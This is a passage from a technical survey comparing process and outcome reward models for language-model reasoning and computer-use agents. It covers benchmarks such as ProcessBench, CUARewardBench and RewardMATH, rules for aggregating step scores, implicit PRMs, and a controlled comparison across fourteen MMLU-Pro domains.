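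Two models can have similar best-of-8 scores but differ greatly in how well they grade steps. Their 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 69.3% on best-of-8, and Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which grades whole answers, scored 68.9%. On ProcessBench, the PRM scored 78.3 and Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B scored 38.9.

Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of test, and their results support this. A developer who only wants correct final answers can reasonably give more weight to best-of-N, but a high score there is not evidence that a PRM can check reasoning. Their ProcessBench scores may be somewhat inflated because the PRMs were trained on solutions by Qwen models, which also wrote many of the solutions in the test.

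Song and colleagues likewise found almost no relation between PRMBench scores and best-of-8 accuracy. Across seven PRMs, the rank correlation averaged −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all seven had best-of-8 accuracies between 72.7% and 75.1%, so chance could easily change their ranking.

### Grading computer-use agents

*CUARewardBench* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, applies both kinds of grading to agents that operate a computer. Such an agent gets an instruction, looks at screenshots, and clicks and types until it judges the task complete. The benchmark consists of recordings of seven agents using desktop software, such as a web browser and a spreadsheet.

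People labelled 272 recordings, 139 as successes and 133 as failures. To succeed, the agent had to do what the instruction required without harmful side effects. People also labelled 346 individual actions, 182 as good and 164 as bad, depending on whether the action made success more or less likely. These are progress labels like those of Setlur and colleagues, except that people judge the change in the likelihood of success. The annotators looked for good actions that weren't obvious and bad actions that seemed reasonable. They included bad actions from successful recordings and good ones from failures, so a model can't do well just by guessing how the recording ends.

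CUARewardBench reports "ORM" and "PRM" results, but both come mostly from the same vision-language models given different prompts. The results therefore compare performance on two tasks, not two ways of training a reward model.

| Task | Best single model | Always giving the commoner label |
|---|---|---|
| Judge final success | 82.0% | 51.1% |
| Judge one action | 67.9% | 52.6% |

Both of the best results come from GLM-4.5V-106B. The paper's text gives 80.1% as the best accuracy on final success, but its results include 82.0% for the same model with another prompt, a difference within the margin of error for 272 recordings. Judging actions looks much harder than judging final success, though part of the gap must come from deliberately choosing deceptive actions.

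Prompt wording affected the results much as a cut-off does. With one model, a stricter prompt raised the share of "success" verdicts that were correct from 70.9% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of "failure" verdicts that were correct from 76.1% to 71.7%.

CUARewardBench also tests a method that accepts a verdict only when three combinations of model and prompt agree. For actions, 81.7% of the "good" verdicts and 85.1% of the "bad" verdicts were right. The published rates imply that the method gave a verdict on only about 45% of actions, and on about 65% of recordings when judging final success. The team hasn't tested whether an agent would learn well from these cases alone.

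Some reward model failures come from missing information. In one recording, the agent had to compress an image to under 600 KB, but the screenshots didn't show the file size. A program could check the file size directly, and CUARewardBench suggests combining such programs with reward models.

CUARewardBench has no preference pairs, so it can't test a preference reward model in the usual way. It labels only about 1.3 actions per recording, too few to test whether a model can find the first mistake in a run. It mostly excludes redundant actions because people found them hard to identify reliably. All the tasks come from OSWorld, and the team limited the recordings to fewer than 25 steps.

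### Two accuracies for one reward model

*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also reports separate accuracies for steps and outcomes, but computes both from the same step scores. Its reward model writes an assessment of each step and ends it with a score of +1 or −1. Process accuracy is how often the model judges a step correctly, and outcome accuracy is how well its step scores predict whether the run succeeds. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained the reward model alongside the policy and measured both accuracies before and after training.

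| Setting | Process accuracy | Outcome accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 86.0% → 91.3% | 55.2% → 60.4% |
| Text-based household game | 47.0% → 56.4% | 59.6% → 62.5% |

In computer use, the reward model was much better at judging steps than at predicting outcomes, while in the game it was the other way round. A developer who saw only one column could misjudge where the model is weak.

The 91.3% is not directly comparable with the 68% that models reached on CUARewardBench. Wang and colleagues took their step labels from a majority vote by a larger Qwen model, not from people, so process accuracy here means agreement with that model. They also didn't select deceptive steps. With OpenCUA-72B as the labelling model instead, the reward model still improved, from 83.4% to 89.9%.

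The two abilities can also pull against each other in training. For each verdict $S_j$ on a step, the reward model receives

$$\Big(O + \lambda\,\bar{S}\Big)\,S_j,$$

where $O$ is +1 if the run succeeded and −1 if it failed, $\bar{S}$ is the average of the model's three verdicts on that step, and $\lambda$ sets how much its own verdicts count. Suppose the run failed, but all three verdicts on a step were +1. With $\lambda = 1$, the terms in brackets cancel and the reward is 0. With $\lambda = 4$, each verdict earns +3, so the model gains by agreeing with itself despite the failure.

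In the household game, raising $\lambda$ from 1/4 to 4 increased process accuracy from 51.8% to 57.4% and reduced outcome accuracy from 62.5% to 60.2%. Both changes are in the direction expected from the formula, though the drop in outcome accuracy is small.

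## Converting one kind of score into another

A best-of-N test needs one score per answer, while ProcessBench needs a judgment on each step. If a reward model produces the other kind of score, someone has to convert its scores before testing it, and the conversion method can change the result.

### From step scores to an answer score

Suppose a PRM gives the steps of a solution the scores $p_1, \dots, p_K$. Researchers turn these into one score with an aggregation rule:

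- The minimum rule takes the lowest step score.
- The product rule multiplies all the step scores.
- The mean rule averages them.
- The last-step rule keeps only $p_K$.

Cheng, Li and colleagues describe the minimum and the product of the step scores as the usual choices for best-of-N. The two rules can rank the same solutions differently. If solution X has six steps scored 0.9 each, and solution Y has two steps scored 0.8 and 0.95, the minimum favors X (0.9 to 0.8) but the product favors Y (0.76 to about 0.53).

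| Rule | X | Y | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.80 | X |
| Product | 0.53 | 0.76 | Y |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.875 | X |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.95 | Y |

Which rule makes sense depends on what the step scores predict. The product suits scores that give the probability that a step is correct if all the earlier ones are. From such scores, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* builds the probability that the first error comes at step $j$:

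$$P(\text{first error at } j) = (1-p_j)\prod_{t<j}p_t.$$

For Y, the formula gives a probability of 0.20 that the first error is at step 1 and 0.04 that it is at step 2. The remaining 0.76, which is the product of the step scores, is the probability of no error. On this reading, Y is the safer choice because X has six steps where an error could occur.

But Uesato and colleagues' step labels record whether all the steps so far are correct. For a PRM trained on those labels, the score at the last step already covers the whole solution. Multiplying the scores from all the steps would count any doubt about the first step again at every later step.

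The product makes even less sense for a PRM that forecasts success. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains its process verifier on percentages instead of 0/1 labels, like the soft labels in *Math-Shepherd*. The steps of a correct solution to a hard problem might score 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 as success becomes more likely. The minimum of these scores is 0.2 and their product is 0.1, but the final forecast is certain success, so the last step's score is the natural choice for the whole solution.

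The product and the mean also depend on the exact step scores. Suppose a developer recalibrates the PRM so that 0.8 becomes 0.85, 0.9 becomes 0.98 and 0.95 becomes 0.99. The steps still rank in the same order, but the product is now 0.89 for X and 0.84 for Y, so the preference flips. A preference based on the minimum or the last step can't flip in this way.

Solution length also affects the combined score, because an extra step can lower the minimum or product of the step scores but never raise it. Lee and colleagues point out that stepwise aggregation often fails to reward long solutions that recover from an early error, though the choice of aggregation rule made little difference in their own comparison.

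### RewardMATH

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH, an early attempt to rank different kinds of reward model on the same solutions. It was built to replace RewardBench's mathematics pairs, each of which compares a human solution with a model's. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on language models for mathematics, notes that the human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed, which may partly explain why accuracy on the pairs exceeds 95%.

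For each problem, RewardMATH gives the reward model one correct solution, rewritten by GPT-4, and nine wrong solutions from various models. As in RewardBench 2, the reward model passes only if it scores the correct solution highest, so random scores would pass 10% of the time. Because this rule is strict, Kim and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on down to 1/10. A model that always put the correct solution second would have an accuracy of 0 and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5.

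A preference reward model's scores need no conversion, but a PRM's step scores must be combined using an aggregation rule. The RewardMATH project page doesn't specify the rule, even though X and Y show that the choice of rule can change which solution ranks first.

Generative judges rated each solution separately. Outside the GPT-4 family, most had accuracies close to zero, and Kim and colleagues found that they gave correct and incorrect solutions the same rating. Random numbers would have done better because they rarely tie. If the test had split the credit among tied solutions, a judge that rated all ten the same would have scored 10%. The near-zero results show that these judges failed to single out the correct solution, but the exact accuracies depend on how the test scores ties.

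According to *AceMath*, most reward models scored around 30% or lower on RewardMATH, and their ranking differed from the one on RewardBench. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, one of the top models on RewardBench, fell below Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which had come last there. Internlm2-7b-reward scored highest on RewardMATH.

Some of what RewardMATH measures may be the ability to do mathematics. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) tested eight open models from the Llama and Qwen families and found a correlation of 0.83 between their accuracy on MATH and their RewardMATH scores. A model that can solve a problem itself could recognise the right answer without checking the steps.

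Kim and colleagues also tested whether RewardMATH predicts over-optimisation, which happens when selecting or training more heavily on a reward model's score starts to lower the true reward. Cobbe and colleagues saw this when they sampled more than 400 answers per problem. In a synthetic experiment, a second reward model stood in for the true reward. When the reward model being optimised had less training data, this stand-in reward peaked sooner, while the chosen answers were still fairly close to what the policy normally writes.

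Kim and colleagues then ran best-of-N with published reward models on answers from a single policy, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. They report that reward models with higher RewardMATH scores collapsed less as selection became stronger. The Oasst model over-optimised quickly despite ranking high on RewardBench. This is good evidence that RewardMATH is the better guide to best-of-N in mathematics. The agreement isn't surprising, though, because both tasks require a reward model to find a correct solution among many model-written ones. The team later used over-optimisation to judge the design of reward-model tests more generally in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025).

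### Step scores from outcome labels

Researchers also convert in the other direction. *AutoPSV* (2024) turns an outcome-trained model's estimates of success partway through a solution into step labels. It computes the relative change in the estimate from one step to the next, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a change of −50%, and uses a threshold to locate the first error. It then trains a process verifier on the labels.

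*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model with only outcome labels, without step labels. It scores an answer with the log-ratio part of the DPO reward, $r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference. The training loss is either cross-entropy on $\sigma(r)$ or a preference loss on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

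A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the parts, so the logarithm splits the score into a sum over steps:

$$r(y)=\sum_t r_t, \qquad r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

A step gets a positive reward if the trained model assigns it a higher probability than the reference does. Solution C to the bill-splitting problem goes wrong only in the last line. Suppose the trained model assigns its three steps 1.2, 1.1 and 0.2 times the probability that the reference does. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value used in the paper, the rewards are 0.009, 0.005 and −0.080, and they add up to −0.067. Only the last step gets a negative reward, even though C is labeled only as having a wrong answer.

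Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit PRM. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the term for a wider group of methods that infer step rewards without step labels.

They also prove that the running total of the rewards, $q_t = r_1 + \dots + r_t$, is a forecast:

$$q_t=\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

The right-hand side averages the scores of all the ways the reference model could finish the solution, with extra weight on high scores. If half of the continuations score 0.1 and half score −0.1, the ordinary average is 0, the maximum is 0.1, and $q_t$ with $\beta = 0.05$ is 0.066. For fixed final scores, a very large $\beta$ brings $q_t$ close to the ordinary average, like a soft label from continuations, and a very small $\beta$ brings it close to the maximum, like a hard label. The step reward $r_t = q_t -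 q_{t-1}$ is the change in this weighted average from one step to the next, so it is a kind of progress.

This result guarantees only that the step scores are consistent with the model's own answer scores, which may be wrong. Its proof is an algebraic identity that holds for any two language models, even untrained ones.

The formula also limits how high the scores can go. Before the first step, $q_0$ is 0, so the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers to any problem must be 1. If the reference model solves a problem 95% of the time, then with $\beta = 0.05$ the average score of its correct answers can't exceed $0.05\ln(1/0.95)$, or about 0.003. The sigmoid of this is 50.1%. The scores can still rank answers to the same problem, but $\sigma(r)$ can't be a realistic probability of correctness, even if the model is well trained.

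Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. They tested the reward models on 500 MATH problems, using three policies and 4, 16 or 64 answers per problem. They scored each answer by its lowest step reward. The table shows the average over the nine combinations of policy and number of answers.

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
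| No selection, one answer per problem | 39.1% |
| Implicit PRM, KTO loss | 45.7% |
| AutoPSV, retrained on the same data | 45.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no reward training | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained on the same data | 47.8% |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy loss | 48.4% |
| Best published PRMs in the comparison | 49.1% |
| Implicit PRM, DPO loss | 50.4% |

DPO did best. Math-Shepherd took about 39 times as much computing for data collection and training as the cross-entropy version. The paper's claim that all its variants beat the baselines doesn't fit the result for KTO, a preference loss that doesn't need pairs. Cross-entropy's 0.6-point lead over Math-Shepherd is also too small to mean much on 500 problems. Cross-entropy has a practical advantage over DPO because it doesn't need pairs and can learn from a single answer per problem.

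Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because these labels came from noisy continuations and a better training method might have made good use of them. The results also come from best-of-N, which can favor a PRM that ignores flawed steps, so they don't show that the lowest-scoring step is usually the wrong one.

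### Step preferences from whole-answer scores

For open-ended prompts, *OpenPRM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses existing preference reward models, which it calls ORMs in the broad sense. The method samples 64 answers to each prompt and scores every answer with these models. It then splits the answers into sentences and merges similar sentences from different answers into a tree. Each sentence gets the average score of the answers that pass through it.

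Suppose three answers share an opening sentence and score 4, 3 and 2, while two others share a different opening and score 2 and 1. The first opening averages 3.0 and the second 1.5, so the first becomes "chosen" and the second "rejected". OpenPRM trains on these pairs and on pairs of whole answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, so it is both a process model and a preference reward model.

The table shows RewardBench scores before and after further training.

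| Starting model | Before | After training on whole-answer pairs | After training on tree pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 84.4 | 87.7 | 89.4 |
| InternRM | 87.6 | 88.4 | 91.1 |

Whole-answer pairs alone account for 3.3 of the 5.0 points gained for FsfairX, but only 0.8 of the 3.5 gained for InternRM. When the team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the same two ways, the tree pairs added only 0.4 points. The tree pairs may also have added more prompts, since they come partly from a dataset that the whole-answer training seems not to have used. Sentence-level preferences therefore plausibly help, but these results don't fully isolate their effect.

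Training on the tree raised InternRM's score on the human step labels in PRM800K's test set from 61.0 to 68.1. Three PRMs trained only on mathematics scored between 56.9 and 61.3. The training also reduced the correlation between an answer's length and its score from 0.37 to 0.05.

The same paper tests mathematics PRMs on RewardBench, where Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 39.6% on the safety section, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its step scores have no clear meaning for a refusal, whichever rule is used to aggregate them.

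OpenPRM's tree adds no new judgement of any sentence. If the original reward models give high scores to confident but false answers, the sentences that lead to those answers will get high scores too.

### When outcome data are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study how much is lost, in principle, when a learner sees only the total reward of a solution. In their setting, each step $a_h$ taken in state $s_h$ earns a reward $r^*(s_h,a_h)$. Process data show every one of these rewards, and outcome data show only their sum $R$ over $H$ steps. The conversion looks for the step-reward function whose totals best match the observed ones:

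$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\sum_{\text{solutions}}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)-R\Big)^2.$$

This can work because solutions share steps. Suppose the first step can be a or b, the second can be c or d, and the reward for the second doesn't depend on the first. If the total reward is 0.9 for ac, 0.5 for ad and 0.6 for bc, then c is worth 0.4 more than d, and the total for bd must be 0.2. The totals don't show how the 0.9 is split between a and c, but you don't need to know that to choose between solutions.

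Their main theorem bounds the error when the recovered rewards predict how well a policy $\pi$ will do. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average total reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the prediction, $n$ is the number of solutions, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, of how often $\pi$ reaches a state and takes a given step there to how often $\pi_{\text{off}}$, the policy that produced the data, does the same.

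The theorem shows that outcome data are no harder to learn from than process data, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps. It assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the solutions are independent samples from one policy. Its guarantee also means little unless coverage is good. With coverage held fixed, ten times as many steps requires 1,000 times as many solutions for the same guarantee, although fewer may be enough. Jia and colleagues extend the result to pairs of solutions labelled according to the Bradley-Terry model.

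The coverage condition is hard to meet for language models. The theorem improves on older results because different solutions can pass through the same state, as different chess games can reach the same position. But if the state is all the text so far, the last state and step together contain the whole solution. The coefficient $C$ is then the largest ratio for whole solutions, which is the quantity the theorem was meant to avoid. If a new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps, the ratio is about 3,300. Poor coverage also weakens the guarantee for process data, so the comparison between outcome and process data still holds, but neither guarantee is then very useful.

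The theorem's step rewards also differ from the labels in PRM800K. In the bill-splitting problem, solution B's steps are valid, invalid and valid, and solution C's are valid, valid and invalid. Both sets of labels add up to 2, but only B has the right answer, so the outcome can't be the sum of those labels. A function that gives 0 to every step except a correct final line would satisfy the theorem without measuring whether the reasoning is valid. Jia and colleagues' result therefore supports using outcome data to train a policy to give correct answers, but it doesn't show that outcome data can replace human labels in a tool for finding errors.

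They also prove that, for PRMs built from forecasts, the progress (or advantage) function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, while the forecast itself can lead to a worse policy. To see why, suppose a policy's chance of success starts at 0.5.

| Solution | Chance of success after each step | Sum of forecasts | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising start, wrong answer | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
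| Poor start, right answer | 0.3, 0.4, 1 | 1.7 | +0.5 |

Training that maximised the sum of the forecasts would favour the wrong answer. The sum of the changes from one forecast to the next favours the right one, because the intermediate forecasts cancel and leave only the final result minus the starting chance.

### What a converted score measures

Combining step scores into one score keeps some evidence about the whole answer but loses the location of the error. Converting an outcome score into step scores can preserve the total, as the log-ratio does exactly, but requires an assumption about which steps deserve the credit. A test of the converted score therefore evaluates both the reward model and that assumption.

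Published comparisons make different assumptions about how to combine step scores. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba tested the original Math-Shepherd PRM by multiplying its step scores, while Yuan and colleagues tested it by taking the minimum. Yuan and colleagues trained their own implicit PRMs by fitting the sum of the step rewards. Selecting responses by that sum would make an implicit PRM an ordinary outcome-trained scorer, but their best-of-N results use the minimum, which training never directly optimised.

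Their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggest how much the scoring method can contribute. They scored answers using the model's own probabilities, without a reference model or any training on their outcome labels. This raised accuracy from 39.1% for a single answer to 45.8%. The best implicit PRM reached 50.4%, so more than half of its gain was available without any reward training. Llama had already had preference training, which probably helped.

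Yuan and colleagues also found that removing the reference model from the trained DPO version caused little or no loss. On RewardBench, removing it lowered Mixtral's score far more. One possible reason is that Yuan and colleagues compared one policy's answers to the same problem, whereas RewardBench often compares answers by different writers, and the raw probabilities of those answers can differ for reasons unrelated to quality.

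## A controlled comparison of four reward models in fourteen domains

In most comparisons of outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs), the two differ in their backbone, their training solutions or both. Lee and colleagues removed most of these differences by building four reward models from the same backbone, starting from the same solutions. Two are a discriminative ORM and PRM. The other two are a generative ORM and PRM, which write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict.

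In mathematics, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as it had in Lightman and colleagues' experiments. Across 14 subject areas, the two performed about equally well, and the generative ORM beat all the others.

### How the four models learn and score

The wider test uses MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in domains such as law, physics, history and health. The data come mostly from the *VersaPRM* project, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 84,098 solutions to 5,750 training questions. The outcome labels come from an answer key. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, produced the step labels: it was given each solution with the correct answer and identified the first bad step, if there was one.

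The discriminative models train with the usual cross-entropy losses. The PRM trains on the steps up to the first wrong one, and a solution's score is its lowest step score.

The generative models learn from written checks of solutions. Lee and colleagues had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, write four checks of each solution, and kept only those that agreed with the known labels. For the generative ORM, a check had to give the right verdict on the final answer. For the generative PRM, it had to match the step labels through the first wrong step. Suppose a solution first goes wrong at step 3 and ends in a wrong answer. A check that marks step 2 as wrong and concludes that the answer is wrong can be used to train the ORM but not the PRM.

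Both generative models then learned to write checks like the ones that passed. At test time, the model writes $M$ checks $v_1, \dots, v_M$ of a solution $x$, and the score is the average probability of a final "Yes":

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{p(\text{Yes}\mid x,v_i)}{p(\text{Yes}\mid x,v_i)+p(\text{No}\mid x,v_i)}.$$

$M$ was 10 on MMLU-Pro and 16 in mathematics. The generative PRM learns to end with "Yes" only if it has accepted every step, so it needs no separate aggregation rule.

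### What changed outside mathematics

For the mathematics test, all four models were trained on PRM800K and then chose among 16 solutions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated for each GSM8K or MATH problem. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, which did worse than a majority vote when the backbone had 1.5 billion parameters. Both generative models beat the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM.

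The table shows best-of-16 accuracy on 2,063 MMLU-Pro test questions, with a 14-billion-parameter backbone and five policies. The last row is the plain average of the five above it.

| Policy | Majority vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
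| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |
| Average | 59.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 69.2% | 65.5% |

The discriminative ORM and PRM differ by at most 0.8 points. The generative ORM leads the next-best model by 2 to 5 points with every policy. The standard error of a single accuracy is about one point, so a lead with all five policies is unlikely to be luck. In an earlier version of the paper, Lee and colleagues used only one training run per model on MMLU-Pro. The revision averages five runs for this backbone, and the pattern held.

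Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM "not competitive". That is fair compared with the generative ORM, but with 16 solutions per question, the generative PRM is level with the discriminative models. It falls behind them when there are fewer solutions. With four per question, it averages 60.9%, while the discriminative ORM averages 62.5% and the discriminative PRM 62.1%.

The PRMs compared less well outside mathematics, but the generative ORM had the best overall results in both settings, so the reversal is limited.

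The team also tested how well each model classified single solutions as right or wrong, counting any score above 0.5 as "right". Both ORMs had higher F1 scores than both PRMs on MMLU-Pro, but in mathematics the discriminative PRM had a higher overall F1 score than the discriminative ORM. This test is less fair to the discriminative PRM than best-of-N is, because a cut-off of 0.5 on the lowest step score is stricter for longer solutions.

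The generative ORM also performed best with two 8-billion-parameter backbones and, without further training, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exam questions, both generative models did much better than the discriminative ones. When the team trained each model on one MMLU-Pro domain at a time, the discriminative models lost a lot of accuracy and the generative models lost little, which suggests that generative models need less training data.

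### The labels changed along with the subject

Other things changed along with the subject, so these results don't show that step grading suits mathematics but not other subjects.

| | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Source of step labels | people | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
| Outcome label is 1 if | every step is correct | the final answer matches the key |
| Backbones | 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | 8 and 14 billion parameters |
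| Checks kept for the generative ORM | 34,286 | 171,780 |
| Checks kept for the generative PRM | 35,666 | 94,156 |

The second row matters most. In mathematics, the team computed the ORM's labels from PRM800K's step labels, so a solution with a flawed step and a right answer was labeled 0. The best-of-N test then graded the ORM on final answers, which it had not been trained to predict. On MMLU-Pro, the ORM was both trained and tested on final answers. Its training target therefore matched the test better on MMLU-Pro than in mathematics, while the PRM's labels were worse.

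PRM800K is also poor training data for an ORM, because so few of its solutions end in the right answer. This may partly explain the discriminative ORM's weak result in mathematics.

The subject may still matter, but Lee and colleagues' experiments can't separate its effect from the effect of the labels. Either could have removed the PRM's lead.

### Right answers with a wrong step

Lee and colleagues' own explanation begins with solutions that contain an error but still reach the right answer. They call these "aha" solutions, after the moment when a reasoning model detects and corrects its mistake. A PRM is trained as if nothing after the first error counts, so it can miss the correction.

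To test this, they took the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that have at least one wrong step but a correct final answer. Both PRMs did particularly badly on these. A larger backbone improved the ORMs' results and worsened the PRMs'.

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba used these same 521 solutions, but gave PRMs credit for finding the wrong step. This comparison gives a PRM credit for accepting the solution despite that step, because the final answer is right. All 521 answers are right, so a model that accepted everything would get a perfect score. The larger PRMs may have done worse here because they were better at finding errors.

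"Recovery" also overstates what happens in some of these solutions. ProcessBench's labels show that a step is wrong, but not whether the policy later corrected it. Solution B to the bill-splitting problem would count as an "aha" solution, even though it gets the right fraction by accident.

The ORMs might have done well on this group by recognising the right answers. To check, Lee and colleagues replaced all the steps except the last with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' scores fell sharply, and fell further with the larger backbone. The scores must therefore depend on more than the last step. This doesn't show that the ORMs check the reasoning, since a model that scored only the text's coherence would also give lower scores to solutions containing unrelated steps.

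The main results are also based on final answers. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so some solutions with faulty reasoning will be right by chance, and a PRM loses credit for rejecting them. This matters most to users such as lawyers and doctors, who need the reasoning to be sound.

### Does error grow with length?

The paper also has a mathematical argument that PRMs get worse as solutions get longer. Suppose a PRM estimates, for each of $T$ steps, the probability that the step is correct given that the earlier ones are, and multiplies the estimates. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the error in the log of the score is the sum of $T$ separate errors. Unless these cancel out, their sum tends to grow with $T$. If $f$ is the true probability that the solution is correct and $\hat f$ is the PRM's estimate, the theorem for the discriminative PRM says

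$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\log \hat f - \log f)^2\big] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is a lower bound on the average variance of the step errors. The second term allows for some cancellation, since errors up to $k$ steps apart may be negatively correlated, with a covariance no lower than $-\rho$. The theorem for the generative PRM adds a variance term because the written checks are random samples. For an ORM, the expected squared error stays below a constant that doesn't depend on $T$.

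For example, suppose the step errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log scale. The log score is then typically off by 0.22 for five steps and 0.45 for twenty, which puts the PRM's estimate off by a factor of about 1.25 and 1.56, respectively.

The theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion about ORMs. It assumes that the variance of an ORM's error has a bound that doesn't depend on solution length, and this gives a similar bound on the expected squared error. Experiments would have to show whether an ORM judges a 50-step solution as reliably as a 5-step one.

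The PRM half assumes the product rule, but in the experiments the discriminative PRM scores a solution by its lowest step score. The error in a minimum can't exceed the largest error on any single step, so it doesn't accumulate in the same way. If all the steps in the example are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve, going from five steps to twenty quadruples the expected squared error of the product but only about doubles that of the minimum. The minimum's error still grows with length, but not linearly. The product rule describes the generative PRM better, because the chance that it accepts every step is the product of the chances that it accepts each one in turn.

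The proofs also assume that if the final step is correct, all earlier steps are correct. This assumption rules out the "aha" solutions, so the theorems and the argument about recovered errors apply to different cases.

The choice between product and minimum made little difference. Best-of-16 accuracy with the product was at most 0.4 points lower than with the minimum for any of the five policies. If multiplying many noisy estimates seriously reduced accuracy, that gap should have been larger. The mean rule lowered accuracy by up to 2.5 points, which is more than the largest gap between the discriminative ORM and PRM, so their tie depends on a sensible choice of rule.

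Lee and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for the effect of length. On MMLU-Pro, the PRMs' F1 fell considerably relative to the ORMs' as the number of steps in a solution increased. They also correlated the average number of steps in each of the 14 domains with each model's improvement over a majority vote.

| Model | Correlation with number of steps |
|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | 0.316 |
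| Discriminative PRM | −0.058 |
| Generative ORM | 0.399 |
| Generative PRM | −0.608 |

With 14 domains, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the generative PRM's does. For the discriminative PRM, length and usefulness in best-of-N are essentially unrelated in these data.

### Noisy step labels

Another possible cause is the quality of the step labels. To test this, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K, retrained the PRMs and tested them on GSM8K solutions. The discriminative PRM was highly sensitive to the flipped labels, while the generative PRM was more robust.

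However, a language model's labelling errors are unlikely to be random. The model will tend to make the same kind of mistake on the same kind of step, and a PRM can learn a consistent mistake more easily than scattered ones. The experiment shows that label noise can hurt a discriminative PRM, but it doesn't show how much the noise hurt performance on MMLU-Pro.

A relabelling experiment gives more direct evidence that those labels are unreliable. In *ContextPRM*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini relabel the same 84,098 training solutions by criteria that put more weight on whether each step follows from the previous one. The first error moved to an earlier step in 42.8% of the solutions. This figure includes solutions that had no error under the original labels, a quarter of which now had one. Some of the changes reflect the stricter criteria rather than mistakes in the old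 labels, but two sets of labels that disagree this often can't both reliably mark where solutions go wrong.

In domains far from mathematics, a PRM trained on the new labels in the ordinary way was only about half a point better than the original VersaPRM. *ContextPRM* also introduces a training method that shows the model just the question, the previous step and the current step. With the new labels and this method, weighted voting beat a plain majority vote by 6.5 points in those domains, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM. A PRM's results on these data therefore depend a lot on its design, and Lee and colleagues tested only a standard design.

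Replacing about 60% of the step labels with better ones from Gemini 2.0 Flash raised the discriminative PRM's best-of-16 accuracy from 65.6% to 66.6%, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy. The discriminative ORM scored 65.4% in the same results. The PRM's lead is only about one point, and the new labels made almost no difference with fewer solutions per question, but the result suggests that poor step labels partly explain the tie between the two models. The generative ORM was still far ahead, at 70.0%.

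### What the filter removed

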